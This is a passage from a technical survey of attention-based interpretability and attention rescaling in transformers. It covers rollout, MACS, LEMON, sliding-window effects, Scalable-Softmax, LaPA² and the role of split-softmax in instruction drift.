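All these methods treat the layers as separate witnesses, although each layer works on the output of the one below. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced, tries to trace the mixed vectors back to the original tokens. It has four steps:

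1. Average the heads in each layer, which gives a matrix A with one row and one column per token.
2. Add the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It stands for the residual connection, through which a layer adds its output to a token's vector instead of replacing it.
3. Divide by 2 so that each row sums to 1 again: R = 0.5A + 0.5I.
4. Multiply the matrices of all layers, from the last to the first.

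The bottom row of the product gives each token's rollout weight for the latest token. This rollout weight is the sum of the weights of all paths between the two tokens, where a path's weight is the product of the weights along it.

Take three tokens under a causal mask, with even attention in every layer. The rows of R are then (1, 0, 0), (1/4, 3/4, 0) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). With two layers, the third token's rollout weight on the first is 1/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 1/4 + 2/3 × 1/6, or 0.32. The middle term is the path that runs through the second token. More layers give these weights:

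| Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 1 if step 2 is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.97 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The first token can attend only to itself, so weight that reaches it stays there, while the other two tokens pass some of theirs to earlier positions in every layer. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for any text, the weight in the product converges on the first token exponentially fast as layers are added, provided there is no residual connection and the model's parameters stay within bounds.

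Abnar and Zuidema's own results don't show this drift because their model had no causal mask. In the last layer, rollout correlated at 0.71 with the blanking test, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. Attention flow, the pipe-network method that Metzger and colleagues later adapted to generative models, reached 0.70. On a sentiment classifier, where they used gradients as the standard of comparison, the correlations were only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention. Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout and attention flow would both favour initial tokens in a causal model, and would first need normalising by how many tokens each position can attend to.

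The drift also distorts curves over time. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives an exact formula for the product under even attention, with and without the identity. For a 100-token prompt and six layers, the formula implies that the prompt's rollout share is about 56% at t = 1,000 and 20% at t = 10,000, compared with raw shares of 10% and 1%. With 32 layers, the rollout share exceeds 99% at both lengths. In a deep model, the prompt's rollout curve can therefore stay flat while its raw share falls tenfold.

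One possible correction is to divide each rollout weight by the value that even attention would give, which makes every token score 1 in the three-token example. However, this would remove real effects of position, including some of the early tokens' advantage, along with the artefact. Chowdhury measured how strongly the vector at the final position responded to small changes in each input token in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model. The response was strongest for the earliest tokens and the last one, and weak in the middle. The same pattern remained after training, with additional peaks.

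How much of the drift is an artefact depends mostly on the factor of one half in step 3. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, replaced it with a weight λ that they measured separately for each layer:

R = (1 − λ)I + λA

λ reflects how much the attention output contributes to the layer's result relative to the vector that the residual connection carries forward. Setting λ to 0.1 in the three-token example changes the weights after 12 layers from 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01 to 0.36, 0.21 and 0.44, so the first and last tokens both outweigh the middle one.

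They tested ten language models with 28 to 80 layers, comparing the average rollout at each position with the average effect of small input changes on the probability of the predicted token. The distance between the two profiles is 0 if they match and 1 if all the weight sits at opposite ends of the text. The distance averaged 0.62 without the identity, 0.60 with the usual half and 0.09 with the measured λ, over 30 combinations of model and text collection. Adding half the identity therefore barely improves the match for deep generative models. Because the profiles are averages over many texts, the close match with the measured λ shows that the method captures the typical effect of position, but not that it picks out the right tokens in a particular text.

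Assuming that attention is spread evenly is a simplification. *LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector before attention, can raise the scores of recent tokens. In one simulation of a model without learned parameters, the more recent of two earlier tokens had the higher second-layer score 64% of the time, or 59% with a residual connection. This is compatible with the drift towards the first token, because single layers can favour recent tokens while the product over many layers favours early ones.

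### Consistency across layers

Lan and colleagues avoid multiplying whole matrices. Their Multi-Layer Attention Consistency Score (MACS) uses only the latest row of each head and gives a high score to input tokens that receive strong attention in layer after layer. At each decoding step, it works as follows:

1. In every head, add up the weight on the generated tokens and divide it equally among the N input tokens.
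2. For each input token, take the highest weight over all heads in the layer.
3. Multiply this maximum by 0.8 and add 0.2, so that one layer without attention cannot reduce the score to zero.
4. Multiply the results of all layers.
5. Convert the products to z-scores over the N input tokens.

The multiplication strongly favours tokens that receive steady attention across layers. Suppose one token has a maximum of 0.5 in each of 32 layers, and another has 1 in half of the layers and 0 in the rest. Both average 0.5, but the steady token's product is 0.6³² and the other's is 0.2¹⁶, about 12,000 times smaller. The z-scores always cover the same N tokens, so their upper limit does not grow as the text gets longer, unlike that of z-scores over a full row.

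Lan and colleagues tested MACS on Llama 3.1-8B with 350 questions from SQuAD 2.0, where each answer is a phrase in a supplied passage. They measured how highly each method ranked the answer's tokens within the passage, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In a second test, they hid passage tokens from the model's attention, starting with either the most important or the least important, and compared the damage. A larger gap between the two is better. AtMan weakens the attention to one token at a time and measures the effect, while AttnLRP traces the output backwards through the model's calculations.

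| Method | Ranking of the answer's tokens | Gap when hiding tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.113 | −0.006 |
| Attention rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 |
| AtMan | 0.315 | 0.055 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 | 0.323 |
| MACS | 0.601 | 0.315 |

Rollout ranked the answer's tokens hardly better than chance. Lan and colleagues attribute this to the accumulation of many weak paths, but the drift towards the first token would have the same effect. MACS also slowed the model less than rollout did. In a summarisation test, the model generated 7.46 tokens per second on its own, 5.69 with MACS and 3.04 with rollout. The rollout figure excludes the texts on which rollout ran out of memory.

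The ranking scores are better than a user could expect in practice. For each question, Lan and colleagues kept the decoding step at which a method ranked the answer best, and finding that step requires knowing the answer. For MACS, that step came before the model started writing the answer in 97.7% of cases. This fits the idea that the model looks up the answer before writing it, but a user would not know which of the early steps to trust.

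Averaging over heads instead of taking the maximum lowered the ranking score from 0.601 to 0.570, and taking the minimum lowered it to 0.443. Removing the added 0.2 lowered it to 0.546. Returning the weight on generated tokens to the input made no real difference (0.601 compared with 0.600), although this step is meant to help with long outputs. The outputs had at most 256 tokens, so the test provides little evidence about longer ones.

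MACS does not correct for attention sinks, which by definition receive strong attention in many layers. The evaluation does not reveal this weakness because it ranks only the passage's tokens, leaving out the special token at the start of the prompt.

### Learning from whole attention maps

A hand-built formula applies to any model but may miss much of the signal, while learned head weights are tied to the model that supplied the training data and can transfer poorly to others. *LEMON*, by Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026), compares the lookback ratio of every head in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B for the same hallucinated token. Both models have 32 layers of 32 heads, but the correlation between the ratios of heads in matching positions was only 0.04. Head 13 of layer 30 had a ratio near the maximum in Llama and near zero in Mistral.

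The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, because swapping two heads, together with the parameters that process their outputs, leaves the layer's function unchanged. Bar-Shalom and colleagues therefore designed LEMON, a neural network that takes attention maps as input and does not depend on the order of the heads. It represents the text as a graph in which each token is a node and each link to an earlier token carries the weights of all heads in all layers. One version applies the same learned calculation to every head separately, and another also mixes information between heads and layers. LEMON combines the attention weights with the probability the language model assigned to each generated token, and after each new token it estimates how likely that token is to be a hallucination.

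LEMON was trained on five language models and tested on a sixth, with each of the six serving in turn as the test model. The table shows the average AUROC over three RAGTruth tasks, multiplied by 100, so guessing gives 50. The labels for some of the models came from another language model, Qwen2.5-32B.

| Detector | AUROC on unseen models |
|---|---|
| Lookback ratio | 51.5 |
| Lookback ratio, after matching similar heads between models | 57.1 |
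| Token probabilities | 59.8 |
| LEMON, heads processed separately | 69.4 |
| LEMON, with mixing | 67.8 |
| LEMON, separate heads, without token probabilities | 65.6 |
| LEMON, token probabilities only | 64.5 |
| LEMON, using fixed head positions | 58.7 |

The fairest way to compare LEMON with the lookback ratio is to leave out token probabilities, so that both use attention alone. LEMON then leads by 14 points, or by 8.5 after heads are matched. The version with fixed head positions does much worse than the others, so most of the advantage on new models seems to come from ignoring head order. Adding attention maps to token probabilities improves the network's score by only about 5 points. The lookback classifier scored near chance when transferred to a new model, which Chuang and colleagues attempted only after fitting a map between the two models' heads.

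LEMON also worked on open questions that the models answered from memory. On ten further models, the version with separate heads averaged 67.7, compared with 53.8 for token probabilities, though each test set had at most 100 examples. Token probabilities did better for Phi-4-mini, at 59.7 compared with 55.1.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues compared LEMON with a plain average in a test on jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to make a model produce harmful content. They took the attention from the prompt's last token to the instructions and averaged it over all tokens, heads and layers. This average predicted successful attacks with a mean AUROC of 58.5, while the two versions of LEMON reached 63.3 and 65.0. On Qwen2.5-3B, however, the plain average beat both versions. The plain average is a mean raw weight per token, so dilution lowers it in longer prompts.

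LEMON rates the tokens a model writes rather than those it attends to, so it can indicate that a sentence is probably wrong but gives no importance scores for parts of the prompt.

### Models with sliding-window layers

Some models combine full-attention layers with sliding-window layers, so the uniform baseline is 1/t in a full layer but 1/min(t, W) in a layer with a window of W tokens. With W = 1,000, the average weight in a window layer at t = 10,000 is 0.001. Multiplying it by t gives a ratio to uniform of 10, while the correct factor, min(t, W), gives 1. Each layer's weights must therefore be multiplied by that layer's own factor before they are averaged over layers.

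A prompt that has left the window gets a weight of exactly zero in that layer. Consider a hypothetical model with 20 window layers and 4 full layers, each of which gives a 100-token prompt a share of 0.3 while the prompt is within its range. At t = 1,000 the average share over all layers is 0.3. At t = 1,100 the window covers tokens 101 to 1,100, so the window layers contribute nothing and the average is 0.05. On a plot, attention to the prompt seems to fade across the whole model within 100 steps, although the full layers still give it the same share. If an attention sink on the first token held most of that share, nearly all of the drop comes at the single step when that token leaves the window.

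Averaging a token's weight only over the layers whose attention range still includes it removes the artificial drop. Plotting separate curves for full and window layers is safer, because the two kinds may attend to the prompt differently. If they do, the average shifts when the window layers drop out. An analyst who uses only the last layer should check its type, since a window layer gives the prompt zero weight for most of a long output.

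MACS has trouble mainly while only part of the prompt is still in the window. Once all input tokens are outside, they all get the same value in the window layers, and the z-scores cancel this common factor. Before that, a token still visible with a maximum weight of 0.1 scores 0.28 in a window layer, while a token that has just left scores about 0.20. Over 20 such layers, this difference compounds to a factor of several hundred.

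The prompt can still have influence through these layers when its weight is zero. Each window layer can draw information from up to W − 1 positions back, so 20 of them with W = 1,000 can reach almost 20,000 tokens back through intermediate tokens. Wu and colleagues prove that the multiplied attention still converges to the first token when every layer has a window, though more slowly.

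## Rescaling attention inside the model as the text grows

Some methods rescale attention while the model is running. This changes the weights that the heads use, so it can change the text the model writes, whereas normalising recorded weights only changes how they are charted. Developers use these methods mainly to make a model work on texts longer than those in its training data, or to keep an instruction effective late in a long output.

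### Why the correction follows the logarithm of length

As shown earlier, a token whose score exceeds all the others by 5 has a weight of 0.60 among 100 tokens but only 0.015 among 10,000. If the gap is g, the token's weight among t tokens is 1/(1 + (t − 1)e^(−g)). To keep this weight constant, e^g has to grow in proportion to t − 1, so the gap has to grow with the logarithm of the length.

Multiplying every score in the row by the same factor widens the gap. A factor of ln t / ln 100 is 1 at 100 tokens and 2 at 10,000, so at 10,000 tokens a gap of 5 becomes 10 and the weight rises to about 0.69. The table shows the effect for other gaps.

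| Original gap | Weight at t = 100 | Weight at t = 10,000, unscaled | Weight at t = 10,000, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.005 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.015 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.039 | 0.94 |

The scaling nearly restores the original weight only when the gap is near a threshold. If the scaling factor is c ln t, where c is a constant, the term e^g becomes t^(cg), which grows faster than the number of competitors if g is larger than 1/c and more slowly if g is smaller. In the table, this threshold of 1/c is ln 100, or about 4.6. Tokens with larger gaps gain weight as the text grows, while tokens with smaller gaps still lose weight, though more slowly than they would without the scaling.

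### Scalable-Softmax

Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, builds this factor into the model:

w(t, j) = t^(c·s(t, j)) / [t^(c·s(t, 1)) + … + t^(c·s(t, t))]

Each head learns its own c, which adds 144 parameters to a model of 162 million. Nakanishi chose the logarithm after training a model to scale the scores by a separate learned number for each text length up to 1,024 tokens. The learned numbers closely followed a logarithmic curve.

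Nakanishi then trained models with and without the factor on about 419 billion tokens, in texts of 1,024 tokens. The factor lowered the training loss by only about 0.008, but it made a much larger difference when the models had to find a seven-digit number hidden in a longer text. The standard model failed beyond short texts, while the model with Scalable-Softmax remained fairly accurate at about ten times the training length. At 8,000 tokens, even the standard model's best attention heads gave almost no weight to the number.

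Dilution may not explain the whole gap. Before these tests, Nakanishi increased a setting of the rotary position encoding 50-fold without further training. The standard model then did worse even on short texts, so the other model's advantage may come partly from tolerating the new setting better.

Adding the factor to an already trained model helps less. Nakanishi set c to 0.168, which makes the factor average 1 over the training lengths. The factor is then 0.39 at t = 10, 1 at about t = 380 and 1.55 at t = 10,000. Heads trained without the factor therefore become less focused at the beginning of a text, which is consistent with the higher loss Nakanishi measured there. A model that used the factor only for the last eighth of training reached nearly as low a loss as one trained with it throughout, but was still much worse at retrieval.

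*Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) reports that Scalable-Softmax improved performance on longer texts for almost every position encoding tested. The same encoding performed best with and without Scalable-Softmax, so sharpening attention does not replace a good encoding.

Some released models also use length-dependent scaling, according to *Scale-invariant attention* (Anson, Wang and Aitchison, 2025), which cites the 2023 Qwen technical report and Meta's 2025 announcement of Llama 4. A developer can restrict this scaling to certain layers or to texts above a certain length, so an analyst should check a model's code before interpreting its attention weights.

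### Dispersion and entropy-based temperature

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that without a correction, every head that attends to the whole text must lose its focus if the text is long enough. Lian's limits already force the weights to shrink if the scores are bounded, so the proof only has to establish that the scores are bounded:

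1. A fixed vocabulary gives the first layer a finite set of possible token vectors.
2. A head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, and an average cannot lie outside the range of the vectors it combines.
3. The other calculations in a layer are continuous, so they turn a bounded range of inputs into a bounded range of outputs.
4. Queries, keys and their dot products therefore stay within limits that do not depend on the length of the text.

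The upper limit on a weight is then e^δ/t, where δ is the difference between the row's highest and lowest scores. Veličković and colleagues measured δ on about 4,000 tokens of computer code. In Gemma 2B, an open model from Google, it averaged 5.7 across heads and ranged from 2.3 to 14.8. At the average δ, no weight can exceed about 7% in a text of that length. At a δ of 14.8, a head could still give 96% of its weight to one token among 100,000, so the theorem hardly restricts the sharpest heads at such lengths.

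Their remedy, adaptive temperature, adjusts each row according to its entropy rather than its length. The temperature θ divides every score, so a value below 1 sharpens the row. The software computes the weights once, measures their entropy H, and then recomputes them with this temperature:

θ = 1 / (−1.791 + 4.917H − 2.3H² + 0.481H³ − 0.037H⁴)

An entropy of 1 gives a temperature of 0.79, and an entropy of 2 gives 0.48. If the formula gives a value above 1, the software leaves the row unchanged. Veličković and colleagues fitted the formula to examples in which the correct item did not have the highest score. A temperature near zero would have put all the weight on the wrong item, so they looked for the temperature that maximised the correct item's weight.

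Adaptive temperature improved accuracy only slightly. A single head trained to find the largest of up to 16 items was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. Adaptive temperature raised accuracy to 57.7% with 1,024 items and 14.0% with 16,384. It cannot help much when the wrong item has the highest score, because dividing all scores by the same number preserves their order.

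Applying the same formula to an already trained Gemma 2B did not work well on thirty algorithmic tasks. The numbers in these tasks often span several tokens, so a head may need to spread its attention over all of them. Fine-tuning Gemma with the formula improved results on nearly all thirty tasks compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Veličković and colleagues still call the method ad hoc, since weights at any fixed temperature above zero must eventually disperse.

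### Protecting recent text

A single factor for the whole row treats a token 10 positions back in the same way as one 10,000 positions back. Anson and colleagues object that attention to the most recent text then still fades as the text grows. They make the correction depend on the distance d between the two tokens:

new score = √(1 + 2 ln(1 + d/10)) × score − 2 ln(1 + d/10)

For a token 990 positions back, the formula multiplies the score by 3.2 and subtracts 9.2. The token needs an original score of 2.9 to match a score of 0 on the latest token. Most distant tokens get very little weight, but one with an exceptionally high score can still get substantial weight.

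Anson and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the original scores are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. The average exponentiated score at distance d is then proportional to 1/(1 + d/10), so tokens 100 to 1,000 positions back receive about as much total attention as those 1,000 to 10,000 positions back. The latest 100 tokens supply about 52% of the expected softmax total at t = 1,000 and 35% at t = 10,000. With no scaling, or with the same scaling factor across each row, they would supply 10% and 1%.

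The next table compares 162-million-parameter models that Anson and colleagues trained on texts of about 4,000 tokens. For the retrieval task, the models trained briefly on the task at the original length and then had to retrieve three hidden numbers. p-RoPE is rotary encoding without its slowest-changing components.

| Method | Loss at 4,000 tokens | Loss at 64,000 tokens | Retrieval at 64,000 tokens |
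|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary encoding | 3.261 | 5.260 | 0% |
| Rotary encoding, log-length scaling | 3.260 | 3.378 | 6.4% |
| p-RoPE | 3.260 | 5.735 | 0% |
| p-RoPE, log-length scaling | 3.256 | 3.317 | 93.9% |
| ALiBi | 3.281 | 3.270 | 0.3% |
| p-RoPE, scale-invariant | 3.244 | 3.247 | 96.9% |

Log-length scaling prevented most of the increase in loss with either encoding, but it made retrieval work only with p-RoPE, so dilution was not the only obstacle. The result for ALiBi, whose distance penalty favours recent text, shows that a model can predict long texts well on average and still fail to find a distant fact. The scale-invariant formula had the lowest loss at both lengths, though its lead over log-length scaling in retrieval was only 3 points. It kept its advantage in loss in a 304-million-parameter model, the largest tested.

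### Restoring the size of the output

A model can also enlarge a head's output without changing the attention weights. Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention*, study a task in which the model must give equal probability to every token that has not yet appeared. A head can solve this by attending evenly to the text and having each token lower its own probability of appearing again. But with n tokens, each contributes only 1/n of its value vector, so its effect weakens as the text grows.

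A one-layer model with even attention can provably learn the task from texts of one and two tokens and solve it on longer texts. If unused tokens score higher than used ones by a margin of C in the short texts, the guaranteed margin at length n is 2C/n, given a condition that limits how strongly any one token affects the scores. At 20 tokens, the guaranteed margin is C/10.

Zsámboki and colleagues divide the attention output by the root mean square of its entries, which cancels the factor of 1/n. They report that the change helped models handle longer inputs in this task and in tests on formal languages.

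Normalisation suits tasks where every token matters, but it may not help a head find a single fact. If the relevant token has 1.5% of the attention weight, normalising the output enlarges its contribution and that of the other 98.5% by the same factor.

### Sharper attention for drafting models

Rescaling is less risky in a drafting model, because the larger model checks every token it proposes. A poor draft costs time but need not change the final text. Park and colleagues use this setting for SharpDraft, which multiplies each query, and therefore every score in the row, by:

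factor = 1 + ln(r) / 5

Here r is the number of tokens outside the top 32, divided by that count at a reference length. If the contrast between the two groups stays fixed, the odds of the top 32 fall by a factor of r, so the log contrast must rise by ln r to restore them. The formula assumes that the log contrast rises by 5 for each unit added to the factor. The software keeps the factor between 1 and 1.65. With a reference length of 2,000 tokens, the factor is 1.32 at 10,000 tokens and reaches its upper limit at about 50,000.

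Qwen3-8B generated text 1.49 times as fast with a drafter called DFlash as without drafting. SharpDraft increased this to 2.68 times, while continuing to train the drafter during generation reached at most 2.14 times. SharpDraft's gains were smaller with two other drafters, from 2.92 to 3.19 times and from 2.58 to 2.73 times. Park and colleagues used greedy decoding in these tests and did not test speed when a server handles many requests at once.

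Sharpening attention by a fixed factor produced most of the benefit, and adjusting the factor to length added little. On 30 maths problems, the average number of tokens produced per check rose from 3.18 to 4.02 with the best fixed factor, 1.35, and to 4.06 with SharpDraft, which adjusts for length. Length still mattered somewhat, since the best fixed factor rose from 1.22 for outputs below 10,000 tokens to 1.49 for those above 20,000.

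A more exact version measured the contrast in each layer and cut the average error in the top 32 tokens' share from 6.2 to 2.4 percentage points. It produced only 2.7% more tokens per check, and requests took 31.5% longer. Restoring the share cannot fix a drafter that gives more weight to the wrong tokens, because sharpening increases that weight further.

### Favouring the prefix and the prompt

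Unlike the methods so far, LaPA², by Yang and colleagues, targets a specific part of the text, raising the attention scores of a prefix that sets the tone or topic. They modelled the prefix's measured share of attention as C/(i + D), where i is the number of generated tokens and D accounts for the fixed length of the prefix and prompt. If attention were spread evenly, C would be the length of the prefix and D the combined length of the prefix and prompt.

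To slow this decline, LaPA² adds a bonus to the score of every prefix token in every head:

bonus = α ln(t / n_P)

Here n_P is the number of prefix tokens and α sets the strength. The bonus multiplies the odds of the prefix by (t/n_P)^α. For a prefix of 20 tokens and otherwise even attention, its share would be:

| Visible tokens | No bonus | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 59% | 67% | 80% |
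| 200 | 10% | 26% | 53% | 92% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 9% | 50% | 99% |

With α below 1, the prefix's share of attention still falls, but more slowly. At α = 1 the share settles at one half, and above 1 the prefix eventually receives nearly all of the attention.

Yang and colleagues tested the bonus with α = 0.5 on GPT-2 Medium, using prefixes such as "Very positive:". Accuracy is the percentage of outputs in which a classifier detected the requested sentiment. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, so lower values usually indicate more fluent writing. Air-Decoding is an existing method that strengthens a prefix's influence by comparing the model's predictions under opposing prefixes.

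| Method | Generated tokens | Accuracy without LaPA² | Accuracy with LaPA² | Perplexity without LaPA² | Perplexity with LaPA² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix alone | 64 | 67.5% | 72.5% | 32.8 | 42.8 |
| Prefix alone | 512 | 64.6% | 73.3% | 23.7 | 35.7 |
| Air-Decoding | 64 | 96.1% | 97.7% | 27.0 | 36.6 |
| Air-Decoding | 512 | 89.1% | 94.3% | 21.7 | 33.7 |

The gains in accuracy were larger for longer texts, but perplexity rose by about half at 512 tokens. Yang and colleagues call this increase moderate, and human raters found the text about as fluent as before. The tests stopped at 512 tokens, so they do not show how the method behaves in texts of thousands of tokens.

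A constant bonus can also help. At 256 tokens, it raised the accuracy of the prefix alone from 68.1% to 79.1%, compared with 76.9% for the length-dependent bonus, though with higher perplexity. Air-Decoding was more accurate with the length-dependent bonus (98.1%) than with the constant one (95.4%).

For Air-Decoding, LaPA² also gives a bonus to the prompt when the model runs without the prefix. The prefix bonus alone raised accuracy from 94.0% to 95.4% and left perplexity almost unchanged. Adding the prompt bonus raised accuracy to 98.1%, but also raised perplexity from 21.9 to 33.9. When the prompts were toxic and the goal was harmless text, the prompt bonus raised the average toxicity score of PREADD, another prefix method, from 27.1 to 35.2.

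Split-softmax similarly raises attention to a system prompt. Researchers also add bonuses to attention scores to test whether attention to a passage affects a model's behaviour.

### Favouring parts of an image

Raising the attention scores of a whole group of tokens can strengthen the wrong ones. In *Visual Attention Never Fades*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier method that raises every image token's score by a fixed fraction of its absolute value. With a fraction of one half, scores of 4 and 1 become 6 and 1.5. After softmax, the first token's weight is 90 times the second's instead of 20 times, so the method mainly strengthens tokens that already stand out.

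In 3,000 image descriptions by the model LLaVA-1.5, this method made attention to the image almost static, although a good description has to move from one object to another. The descriptions gained precision, which measures how accurately they reflect the image, but lost recall, which measures how much of the image they cover.

Jung and colleagues propose a more selective method called SPARC. In each layer, it averages every image token's weight over the heads and compares the result with a moving average of that token's earlier weights:

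relative activation = (current weight − moving average) / moving average

A token that rises from an average of 0.001 to 0.002 scores 1, while one that stays at 0.05 scores 0. Dilution doesn't affect the ranking, since it shrinks all current weights by the same factor. SPARC strengthens attention to the selected tokens and lets the effect build up over decoding steps, to offset the decline in attention to the image.

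Jung and colleagues report that SPARC improved both precision and recall while adding little computation. But its score can miss an object that the model attends to steadily, and a tiny weight that triples by chance scores higher than a large weight that rises by half.

### Comparing attention curves between models

Attention curves from models with and without these methods are not directly comparable. Head A from the earlier examples gives each prompt token three times the weight of each generated token, so its lookback ratio is 0.75 at every step. If the software multiplies the same scores by ln t / ln 200, the ratio rises from 0.75 at t = 200 to 0.81 at t = 1,000, although the original scores favour the prompt no more than before. Dividing the weights by the uniform baseline does not remove this effect, because each row sums to 1 with or without the factor.

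If all scores in a row were multiplied by the same known factor, an analyst can undo the scaling by raising each weight to the power of one over the factor and dividing by the new total. For the token with a gap of 5, this turns the scaled weight of 0.69 at t = 10,000 back into 0.015. With adaptive temperature, the factor is 1/θ, so the analyst has to record θ for every row. For LaPA², the analyst instead divides the odds of the prefix by (t/n_P)^α.

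An analyst needs the attention scores to undo the scale-invariant formula. The formula multiplies scores by different factors at different distances, so the softmax total no longer cancels and the weights alone are not enough. In a model that normalises the attention output, the weights need no correction, but they can fall while the size of the head's output stays the same.

Like weights with the sinks removed, the corrected weights differ from those the model used. They also do not show how the model would have behaved without scaling, because scaling in one layer changes the inputs to the next, and a model trained with scaling learns different queries and keys.

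## Falling attention to instructions and images

Curves of attention over time are the basis for two well-known conclusions, that chatbots drift away from their instructions because they attend to them less and less, and that models reasoning about an image gradually stop attending to it. The evidence for both is mainly raw attention shares, which fall through dilution as any text grows. Studies differ in how much of the fall remains after accounting for length, and in how it relates to the model's behaviour.

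### Instruction drift in long conversations

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, measured drift by letting two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as an instruction to reply only in French. To test a copy at a given round, the researchers replaced the latest message to it with a probe question. A short program then scored the answer from 0 to 1. For the French instruction, the score was the estimated probability that the answer was in French. Some probes made the instruction hard to follow, such as one that asked a chatbot told to be joyful to describe its most disappointing experience.

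Over 200 conversations with random pairs of system prompts, LLaMA-2-chat-70B followed its own prompt less and less and gradually began to follow its partner's. GPT-3.5 followed its own prompt more closely, but its score still dropped by 10%.

To look for a cause, Li and colleagues tracked the system prompt's share of attention in a smaller model, LLaMA-2-7B, over 12 conversations. They plotted one of its 1,024 heads, the eleventh in layer 24. The share stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between replies.

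This is weak evidence for a link, because the attention curve and the behavioural scores come from different models, and a single head may not be typical. Li and colleagues say they observed only a co-occurrence, and they present attention decay as a hypothesis.

### What dilution predicts for a conversation

Li and colleagues point out that if attention were spread evenly over all tokens, the system prompt's share would fall smoothly as the conversation grew, regardless of whose turn it was. The table gives this share for a 50-token system prompt and 200-token messages.

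| Reply | Share at its start | Share at its end | Fall during the reply | Fall before the next reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 11.1% | 44% | 31% |
| 2 | 7.7% | 5.9% | 24% | 19% |
| 3 | 4.8% | 4.0% | 16% | 14% |
| 7 | 1.9% | 1.8% | 7% | 7% |

Dilution produces a drop between replies, because the user's message adds 200 tokens and the plot has no points while the model isn't writing. But each reply also adds 200 tokens, so dilution can't produce a share that drops between replies and stays level during them. The early replies are the most informative, because by the seventh, dilution lowers the share so slowly that the curve would look almost flat anyway.

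Adjusting for length can also turn a constant share into a rising trend. If the system prompt's share stays at 20% throughout the first reply while the competing tokens double from 200 to 400, the average prompt token's weight doubles relative to the average competing token's. A plot of log-odds per token would show attention to the system prompt rising during the reply.

The drop that follows is harder to judge, because a reader would need the number of tokens in each message to tell how much of it is dilution. From a level of 20%, the user's next 200 tokens would lower the share to 14.3% by dilution alone. Only a larger drop would mean that the average prompt token lost attention relative to the average competing token.

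A head can keep a level share without attending to the instructions. It might give a fixed weight to an attention sink at the start of the text and the rest to the last few tokens, as in the example with the same lookback ratios as Head B. Plotting the sink's weight separately would test for this.

### The cone argument

Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the plateaus and drops. A convex cone is a set of vectors that contains every sum of its members and every positive multiple of them. Their proof concerns a simplified transformer that has only attention and residual connections, and it proceeds as follows:

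1. The vectors of the system prompt lie close to a cone with few dimensions.
2. By assumption, each head's value and output matrices turn vectors near this cone into other vectors near it.
3. Softmax weights are positive, so a head's output is a sum of positive multiples of such vectors and stays in the cone's neighbourhood.
4. The model's next token is the rescaled result, so it lies there too, and the argument repeats for every later token.

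The neighbourhood widens a little in the process. If the prompt's vectors deviate from the cone by at most a fraction ε of their length, and all the cone's vectors lie within an angle θ of a central direction, the generated tokens deviate by at most:

ε / √(ε² + cos²θ × (1 − ε²))

With ε = 0.1 and θ = 60°, the limit is about 0.2. User messages have no such limit because the model did not write them. Li and colleagues show that these messages can enlarge the cone, and compare its growth to the system prompt's falling share of attention.

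The theorem doesn't explain the plateaus. It holds for any positive attention weights, including even ones, and when a head's attention is even, the prompt's share falls during a reply, as the table shows. New tokens resemble the prompt's tokens, but we can't infer from this how the head divides its weight between them. If anything, the similarity should make their weights more equal.

One result on user messages also needs more text than the models can hold. If user tokens point in random directions, the cone expands to the whole space with high probability after slightly more than 4D tokens, where D is the number of entries in a vector. For LLaMA-2-70B, D is 8,192, so this takes about 33,000 tokens, while the context window of the LLaMA-2 models is 4,096 tokens. Another result covers partial expansion, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not track how tokens are distributed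 within the cone.

### Split-softmax

The same hypothesis led to a remedy, split-softmax, which raises the system prompt's share in every head. If the share is π, the method replaces it with π^k, where k is between 0 and 1. It multiplies the weights of all prompt tokens by π^k/π and those of all other tokens by (1 − π^k)/(1 − π). The row still sums to 1, and the ratios within each group stay the same. A smaller k gives a stronger effect:

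| Original share | New share, k = 0.9 | New share, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 71% |
| 10% | 13% | 32% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 0.025% | 1% |

Under even attention, the new share is (n_P/t)^k, so it still falls with length, though more slowly. When k = 0.5 and the prompt is a small part of the text, this is almost the same as LaPA² with α = 0.5. However, LaPA² depends on the length of the text, while split-softmax depends on the measured share. Split-softmax therefore intervenes most strongly in heads that attend little to the system prompt, as the last row of the table shows.

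Li and colleagues tested split-softmax on LLaMA-2-chat-70B with 20 ordered pairs of system prompts. They compared it with repeating the system prompt before user messages and with classifier-free guidance, which runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. All three methods lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU, so the researchers compared how well the model followed its system prompt at equal losses of accuracy. Split-softmax matched or outperformed the other methods, and unlike repetition it took up no space in the context window.

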